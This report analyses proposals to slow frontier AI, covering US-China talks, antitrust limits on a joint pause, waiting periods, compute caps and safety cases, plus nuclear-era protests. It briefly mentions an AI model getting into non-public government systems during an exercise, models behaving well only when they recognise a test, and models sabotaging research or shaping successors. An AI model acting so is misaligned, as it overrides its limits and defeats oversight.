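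Its suspicion had some basis. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and he wanted to keep the American advantage during a slowdown. But he also wrote that pacing AI globally would require China's cooperation, which does not fit with a plan to exclude it.

Even an equal slowdown would help the leading country by lengthening its lead in time. Suppose Chinese models are 7 points behind American models on a capability scale and both countries gain 14 points a year. China is then six months behind. If both countries halve their speed, the gap is still 7 points, but China needs a year to reach America's current level. A Chinese official who believes AI is dangerous could still dislike such a deal, especially if it also left China with fewer chips.

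The Chinese government's own response was milder than the Cold War phrase that news reports often credited to "Beijing". *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all sides to work together. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) instead attributes a hostile comment to the commerce ministry. The head of the Ministry of State Security had recently written that China should move faster to build a system for managing AI security risks. The Chinese word he would have used, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and his ministry worries about spies and political unrest as well as rogue models. Neither he nor Guo called for slower development.

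Each side was telling its public that a slowdown would benefit the other. President Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

### The dialogue and the incident channel

Chinese and American officials held one formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials supported the talks partly because Washington could use them to learn about China's advances and weaknesses.

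The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side, so the people discussing dangerous AI were also bargaining over tariffs. That could help if one side will accept a limit on AI in exchange for something else it wants. It could also delay the safety talks whenever trade relations deteriorate.

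At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, on 25 and 26 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They described these, and the later meeting in Shenzhen, differently:

| Matter | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
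| Topics | Risks and benefits; Bessent also expected pre-release checks and human authority over important decisions | Risks and benefits |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | AI must always remain under human control |

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Chinese officials continued to write "artificial intelligence". The difference matters little by itself, but it shows that the two governments could not issue shared wording even for the technology's name.

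The larger gap is that neither government appears to have said publicly which events would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on this, on who would staff the channel, or on what either side should do after an alert. It cites a warning from Christopher LaRoche, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. The danger is realistic. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. Chinese officials who found an American model in one of their own systems might not believe it was an accident.

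A government can also only pass on what it knows. OpenAI's security staff took ten days to discover the July break-ins, and until then even a perfect hotline between Washington and Beijing would not have helped. A hotline would work better if both countries required their developers to report incidents quickly.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks four months before Coxon resigned, so internal dissent did not create the dialogue. Coxon's warning and the calls from company heads may have made the subject more urgent in September. Xi's language resembles what Yao and his colleagues had been recommending, but no public record connects the two.

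### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks. A longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Neither report mentions military AI or a separate session of the dialogue. At the wider summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

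The next day Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions, but his wording was inconsistent. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. It would also be close to the limit on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for keeping. Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how it would work.

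None of this restricts how fast either country trains its models. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri points out that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### Whether neither side can slow down first

China and the United States have both accepted delays without waiting for the other, although Bessent had argued in September that America could not pause because China would not. Chinese officials held back chatbots for political reasons and seem to have slowed DeepSeek for the sake of domestic chips. The American government delayed GPT-5.6, and OpenAI stopped training its best models for several days. So each country can tolerate a short delay when it cares enough about the reason, but these cases do not show that either could tolerate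 a long one.

Neither government has shown much interest in a general slowdown. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. China has not publicly offered to limit its frontier training if the United States does the same.

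The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) blames American policy for much of this. It argues that the chip controls discourage China from joining a safety regime that could not work without China. But lifting the controls would give Chinese developers more computing power without guaranteeing that China would show restraint.

A government that refuses to slow down alone may still be willing to slow down if its rival does too. Outsiders cannot know whether China and the United States would accept a joint limit, because neither has publicly proposed one. They would also need a way to check that both were complying. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights and training, while Washington prefers to protect its companies from binding rules.

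Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so they will have to divide their time between tariffs and any proposal on AI.

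## How rival developers could slow down together

By mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all publicly supported a slower pace, but none could be sure that the others would act on it. Rivals that want to slow down together need a rule defining what everyone must stop doing, evidence that the others have stopped, and a penalty for cheating. They also need legal permission, because American law can treat an agreement among competitors to produce less as a crime.

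When auditors have better evidence, a smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating. Suppose breaking the rule would earn a company $2 billion. If auditors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to exceed $8 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they catch four in five, any fine above $2.5 billion is enough. With no fine at all, even perfect auditors can only embarrass the company. For this reason, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are backed by serious government penalties.

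### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds *per se*, without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

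A criminal antitrust conviction can cost a company $100 million or more and send executives to prison for up to ten years. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. If an agreement to hold back better models cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, they would have lost $120 million and could claim $360 million.

Safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids endangered the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation.

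Judges have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to go slowly, because two earlier agreements of this kind left the public with dirtier air. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay devices that reduce pollution, and the carmakers settled. European law forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

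The legal risk depends on how a pause works. Felstead considers a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because then there is no agreement. It is high if the companies sign a joint contract. Separate contracts with the same auditor would reduce the risk, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The monitoring and penalties that would let companies trust each other would also help a prosecutor prove they had an agreement.

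Companies can avoid most of this risk by asking for a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even for laws that reduce competition, so frontier developers can jointly ask Congress to slow them all down. If Congress then required every developer to stop at some threshold, obeying would not be a conspiracy. Another route, which depends on the president's support, is the Defense Production Act. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims.

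### Guidance, exemptions and a lawsuit

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce US antitrust laws. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. On 23 February 2026 they asked the public what new guidelines should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, from the law firm Wiley. The FTC listed information sharing as a possible subject. CEI, a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, a defined set of activities that the agencies would promise not to challenge. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

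The agencies do not seem to have issued new guidelines since. Antitrust experts were still recommending guidance in November in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a special exemption for AI companies. One noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several preferred business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter could come much sooner than a law, but it would not stop a state or a customer from suing.

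AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" because it suspected that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but it had not become law when she reported on it in September.

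Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. The two requests are compatible, since an exemption could let companies slow down while Congress argued over a law. But the companies would write the terms themselves under an exemption, which is a good reason to prefer the law. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that another senior American official was less dismissive and said enforcers first needed to hear more about the proposed safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller thinks existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than this dispute suggests.

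Four AI companies were sued before they had publicly agreed on anything. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported the case on 21 September, nine days after Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. The suit claims that the companies coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Courts usually require more evidence of an agreement than several executives sharing an opinion. Still, a company that is thinking of supporting a rival's proposal now has to consider how a court might interpret its reply.

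### From Anthropic's June offer to the Paris Call

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, but its conditions were demanding. Several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to decide in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic did not propose answers.

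Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies let embedded evaluators check their safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with a way to check that they comply.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

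The essay came out on a Saturday morning. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it, according to *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Musk's support was the most surprising, because xAI had been absent from the July staff statement. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of these companies, had spoken against slowing down. The endorsements required no sacrifice from the companies and specified no limit.

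Altman said OpenAI would delay its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", though Basu notes that the company was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time. Karpf complains that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing.

Amodei called the White House accord of 29 September only "a start". Under the accord, rival developers meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump's signature would not protect them from antitrust law if they used those meetings to limit training, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' approval does not make an illegal agreement legal unless Congress has authorised it. Agreeing on how to test models carries much less legal risk.

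On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The agreement does not require any signatory to train more slowly. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

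### Amodei's five principles for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation. He wants a law to include at least the following:

1. A risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and public reports of serious incidents.
2. Mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations that they license.
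3. Embedded evaluators at every frontier company.
4. A speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Pacing of the frontier, so that companies take enough time to make their models safe.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

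Very little of what companies and governments have agreed to so far binds anyone:

| Proposal | Who has accepted it | What holds them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, verified slowdown | Anthropic, if other leading developers join | Nothing yet |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and OpenAI for limited projects | Agreements that the companies can let lapse |
| Shared limits among companies in democracies | Several company heads, in principle | Nothing |
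| Coordination with China | Both governments, but only for talks and incident reports | Nothing that concerns pace |
| White House accord | Six companies | A "morally binding" promise |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Their public promise |
| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic, as an experiment | Its own word |
| Five principles | No legislature | Nothing unless they become law |

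### Waiting periods

Amodei's suggested speed limit is a longer, legally required version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. It would apply to any significantly more capable model and last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The wait would give people time to study the new model before it helped build its successor.

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had proposed a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. They argued that the wait would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its own goals.

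An auditor can enforce the rule by checking which model did which research job, so nobody has to judge whether a model is safe. The difficulty is deciding which models count as significantly more capable. Suppose the rule applies to improvements of 5 points or more on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A company could make three improvements of 4 points each and use each new model immediately, gaining 12 points without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait, not with the one just before it.

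A company could also learn a lot from testing the new model during the wait and use the results to plan the next one. If it released the model to customers, a rival might use it for AI research straight away unless the law covered that too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, because he expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay fully automated AI research by only about two months.

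### A cap on computing power for research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), also written for the AI Futures Project, proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. The company would first log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and on what kind of chip. It would convert the hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. People and AI models would then sort the jobs, and any job that improved capabilities would count towards the cap, even if it also improved safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them.

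The published example shows one company before and after such a shift:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The columns add up to slightly less than 100%, probably because of rounding and because Larsen and Dean separately count customers' use that the company later trains on. That use also counts towards capabilities, bringing the capabilities total after the change to 20%.

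In this example, the computing power for capabilities research falls by about 70%, from 64 to 19. Roughly 70% of the freed computing power goes to customers, so the company could sell more while it slowed down. That might make the cap easier for investors to accept than a pause. Safety and other research gets nearly three times as much computing power as before, but only if the company has enough useful work for those chips and people to direct it.

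A cap on capabilities research's share of computing power also weakens as the company grows. If the company's total computing power increased 3.4-fold, 19% of the new total would equal 64% of the old one. Capabilities research would then have as much computing power as before the cap, though still less than it would have had without one. Larsen and Dean estimate that the policy could gain about a year with a stricter cap of 15%, but they think even that would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover.

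Companies could cheat by hiding chips, perhaps at a foreign subsidiary, or by labelling capabilities work as safety research. They could also sell computing power to a friendly company that did the research for them. To discourage false labels, Lifland and colleagues propose requiring a company to use at least 70% of its computing power for customers and at least 25% for safety research, and to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that hid capabilities work there would be giving it to its rivals. Those minimums leave only 5% for everything else, so this version is much stricter than the published example.

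### Approval that depends on a safety case

Regulators could instead let a company proceed only if it has a convincing safety case for its model. This would slow companies more when their models were more dangerous. It would also reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient method, which a cap on computing power would not do.

A limit on each company's risk can sound strict but still allow far too much risk across the industry. Lifland and colleagues suggested, as an illustration, a limit of 1% existential risk per company per month. A company that ran exactly that risk every month would have an 11% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a year. If five companies did so independently, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe within the year would be 45%.

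Nobody can yet measure such risks to within a percentage point. A company could make optimistic assumptions or look for a lenient assessor, and a model might behave well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Officials could also block a company they disliked and cite safety as the reason. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, companies would have reason to fear this.

In August, Lifland and colleagues thought a risk limit was the best system in the long run, but said it needed more preparation and would be vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. In December, Lifland still preferred to start with caps on computing power. He disagreed with Amodei about how promising it was to block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

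| Design | What it limits | Who would check | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Use of a new model in AI research | Auditors with access to job records | Many small improvements |
| Cap on research computing | Share of chips used to improve capabilities | Auditors of all computing use | Hidden chips or false labels |
| Safety-case approval | Estimated risk | A regulator or licensed assessors | Optimistic evidence |

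Records of all computing use would help with all of these designs, because a company could otherwise obey a rule on most of its chips and break it on the rest. Companies could start keeping and publishing such records now. A company that discloses its own figures also takes much less risk under competition law than one that agrees with rivals to limit research.

### How far to slow down

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want a slower pace but disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He still opposes a halt, partly because AI could cure diseases. If his estimate of the time needed is right, the United States could do much of the safety work by itself without losing its lead.

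Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. A pause would provide more time and might persuade Chinese leaders that the offer was serious. But China might also use the pause to catch up, and it would then have less reason to agree.

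Amodei admits that Anthropic's leading position speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who also considers the danger severe, thinks this is a poor trade because he finds the safety standards that Anthropic is setting "still woefully inadequate".

Others fear that any limit would help China. In May 2026 Trump cancelled a signing event for an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to risk that lead. He signed a version of the order in June. Amodei responds that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He supports three bills that include tighter controls on chips.

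David Sacks, who had objected to the government's hold on GPT-5.6, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. Without such exemptions, a $20 million audit would take 20% of a company's revenue if it earned $100 million a year, but 0.04% if it earned $50 billion.

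Exemptions would not help a challenger that had grown large enough to be covered. Under a 20% cap, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival could still use ten times as many for capabilities research, and the rival could no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its chips to research. Limiting every company to the same amount of research computing would remove the leader's advantage. But it would also restrict the leader more than anyone else, so the companies now asking for a slowdown would have more reason to oppose it.

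## Scientists and protest movements in earlier arms races

Scientists and protesters tried several times to restrain the nuclear arms race, with mixed results. In the 1970s, biologists briefly stopped some of their own experiments. Historians know how these attempts ended but still disagree about what caused the outcomes, because a government that changes course during a protest usually has other reasons to do so.

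### The atomic scientists of 1945

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It said that secrecy would not prevent the race, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

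The Franck Report proposed exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before deciding whether to use one on Japan. It argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for any agreement to control nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, it recommended that the United States delay even a demonstration, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and without proof that such a weapon worked.

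The Franck Report came too late to influence the committee advising the government on the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the committee had concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Four of the project's leading scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then rejected a demonstration, so officials could cite experts of their own.

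Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's group, next tried to reach President Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. An earlier draft had opposed any use. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) traces how the petition went up the chain of command to General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and disliked Szilard, and who held it until August. An assistant to the secretary of war then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. At the project's Oak Ridge site, military authorities stopped people from circulating the petition. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures.

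The petition's signatories did not threaten to stop work, and such a threat would have had little force. The Chicago laboratory's main task had been to prove that a chain reaction and plutonium production were possible, and by 1945 the important work had moved elsewhere, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out. Joseph Rotblat, the only scientist known to have quit the project for moral reasons, left in late 1944 without slowing it. Few signatories continued in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get security clearance and others because they did not want to continue.

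The idea of international control outlived the petition. In 1946 the United States proposed giving an international agency control of the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, thinks the offer was sincere. But the Soviet Union was already racing to build its own bomb, Ford notes in *Struggling with The Bomb* (2025), and it rejected the plan.

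### Missile defences near American cities

In 1967 the Johnson administration announced Sentinel, a system of nuclear-armed missiles to shoot down incoming warheads, and presented it mainly as protection against a small Chinese attack. Many scientists feared that the Soviet Union would respond to any defence of American cities by building enough missiles to overwhelm it. They had argued this for years, but most of the public took little interest. Then the Army announced the first ten areas it would survey for bases, and eight were near major cities, although Sentinel's main interceptor had a range of about 400 miles.

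In *Stopping Sentinel*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) give most of the credit for the public opposition that followed to about ten scientists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. One of them, John Erskine, read in his local newspaper in October 1968 that Sentinel missiles might be placed in the suburbs. The group studied the system for two weeks and then called the press. They spoke at public meetings and handed out maps of the 60 square miles that an accidental explosion would flatten. At one meeting in the suburb of Westchester, all but about 25 of nearly 400 people opposed the site. More than 2,000 attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, where construction had already begun nearby.

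The new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted Sentinel in February 1969. In March President Nixon moved the bases away from cities, renamed the system Safeguard and made protecting American missile silos its main purpose. This gave the residents what they wanted but not the scientists, who had worried much more about the arms race than about an accident in the suburbs. They feared that Nixon had made the system politically easier to build.

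However, the protests had turned missile defence into a national issue. For years, Congress had voted money for such systems, and earlier administrations had declined to spend it. Now its committees heard from outside scientists as well as the Pentagon's experts. In August 1969 the Senate split 50 to 50 over Safeguard, which survived on Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote. In 1970 a Senate committee refused to approve four sites intended mainly for defence against China. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two sites. They reduced the limit to one each in 1974.

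Laird told Congress that he had accepted the treaty because, after three and a half years of trying, he did not expect Congress to pay for the full system. In Putnam's two-level game framework, Congress had widened the range of deals Nixon could accept by making the alternative to a deal worse. Laird's testimony is good evidence, though he also had a reason to blame Congress for a compromise that some supporters of missile defence disliked.

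The main rival explanation is that the technology was weak. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) uses Nixon's archives to show that many of the people building the system doubted it. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 of America's Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. The main contractor, Bell Laboratories, warned that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to defence. Nixon later said he had wanted the system as a bargaining chip. Spinardi doubts that this was Nixon's only aim, and cites the diplomat Raymond Garthoff's view that the fight in Congress made Nixon more willing to trade it away.

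Protest probably didn't produce the treaty by itself, because strategy also mattered. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters served disarmament, stability and national advantage at the same time. But Congress had kept voting for missile defence despite years of technical doubts, until voters objected to the sites.

The treaty stopped the race to build missile defenses, but both countries went on adding warheads because the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons limited launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. The only Safeguard site became fully operational in September 1975, and within days the House voted to shut it down. By then the system had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

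### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1983 President Reagan proposed a much more ambitious shield against nuclear missiles. It became a research programme called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Physics Today reported that in mid-June 1985 two physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began circulating a pledge "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". One of their aims was to deny the programme respectability. In the pledge, whose text the American Physical Society reproduces, signatories argued that researchers who took part would give SDI legitimacy just as its managers were recruiting prestigious universities to win support in Congress.

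By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the SDI boycott pledge, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today. Kogut later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. About 90 scientists signed a statement in favour of SDI. Jack Ruina had opposed Safeguard and had deep concerns about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he warned against pressuring colleagues.

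The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that signatories made up 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments. But the programme's university division received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986 and could afford only 10% of them. Even if half of those applicants had joined the boycott, the division would still have had five proposals for every one it could fund. SDI's chief scientist also said most signatories worked in fields the programme did not need.

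The pledge could still have influenced Congress, which every year gave SDI less than Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, requested. The amounts below, in billions of dollars, come from the Missile Defense Agency's *Historical Funding for MDA FY85-16*. American fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
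| 1985 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22% |
| 1986 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 24% |
| 1987 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 33% |
| 1988 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 31% |
| 1989 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 18% |
| 1990 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1991 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 36% |

The shortfall grew in the 1987 budget, which Congress settled after the pledge had become well known. But Congress had been cutting the requests before anyone signed. The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel OKs $1.2-Billion Cut in ‘Star War’ Funds Request* reported that in May 1985 a House panel proposed cutting $1.2 billion from the next year's $3.7 billion request. Opponents were also citing the federal deficit and the fact that SDI had spent only 2.5% of its current budget in five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program’s Foes Seek to Cut 1986 Appropriation*. The largest shortfall came in the 1991 budget, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. The pledge may have strengthened the case for some of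 these cuts, but SDI's budget still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987.

### The nuclear freeze and the dispute over causes

The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, proposed the idea in 1980. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. That November, freeze proposals were on the ballot in nine states, and voters approved them in eight. Reagan opposed the freeze, and the superpowers never adopted it.

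President Reagan wanted to finish a large programme of new nuclear weapons before entering talks with the Soviet Union. Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who took part in the anti-nuclear movement as a student, concludes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that pressure from the movement made the administration start talks earlier than it had intended and prepare its own proposals faster. But he finds that protest has little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin.

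Ford argues that the most important treaty of the decade came from NATO ignoring the protesters. The Soviet Union had deployed a new medium-range missile, the SS-20, and a freeze would have preserved its advantage. NATO instead began deploying comparable American missiles in Europe in 1983, despite huge demonstrations. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate this whole class of missile. Ford also credits Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, which eased tension between the two countries.

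These accounts conflict less than Ford suggests, since protest could have made the talks start sooner while the new missiles shaped the terms. His evidence about the terms is strong, but his evidence about timing is weaker, because we can't infer from the success of a treaty in 1987 when talks would have started without the movement. However, he points out that Knopf himself found no sizeable protest against nuclear weapons when the talks that led to the 1972 agreements began, so protest evidently isn't necessary for arms control.

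Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, analyzed the Cold War statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms talks, even after allowing for several other factors. But the United States made only a few such decisions, and a frightening turn in relations with Moscow could have caused both the protests and the talks. Ford objects that Knopf pays too little attention to such changes in the security situation.

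An earlier case supports both of them. In the 1950s, people in many countries protested against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests. Knopf found that the protests pushed a test ban to the top of President Eisenhower's agenda, even though Eisenhower preferred other proposals. Ford replies that American leaders accepted a ban only once they could test underground and monitor Soviet compliance. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but not underground, and the United States conducted most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

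### Whether dissent could reach the Soviet side

Ford's broader objection is that protest restrains democracies but not dictatorships. Soviet leaders thought so too, and their intelligence services tried to help Western peace movements.

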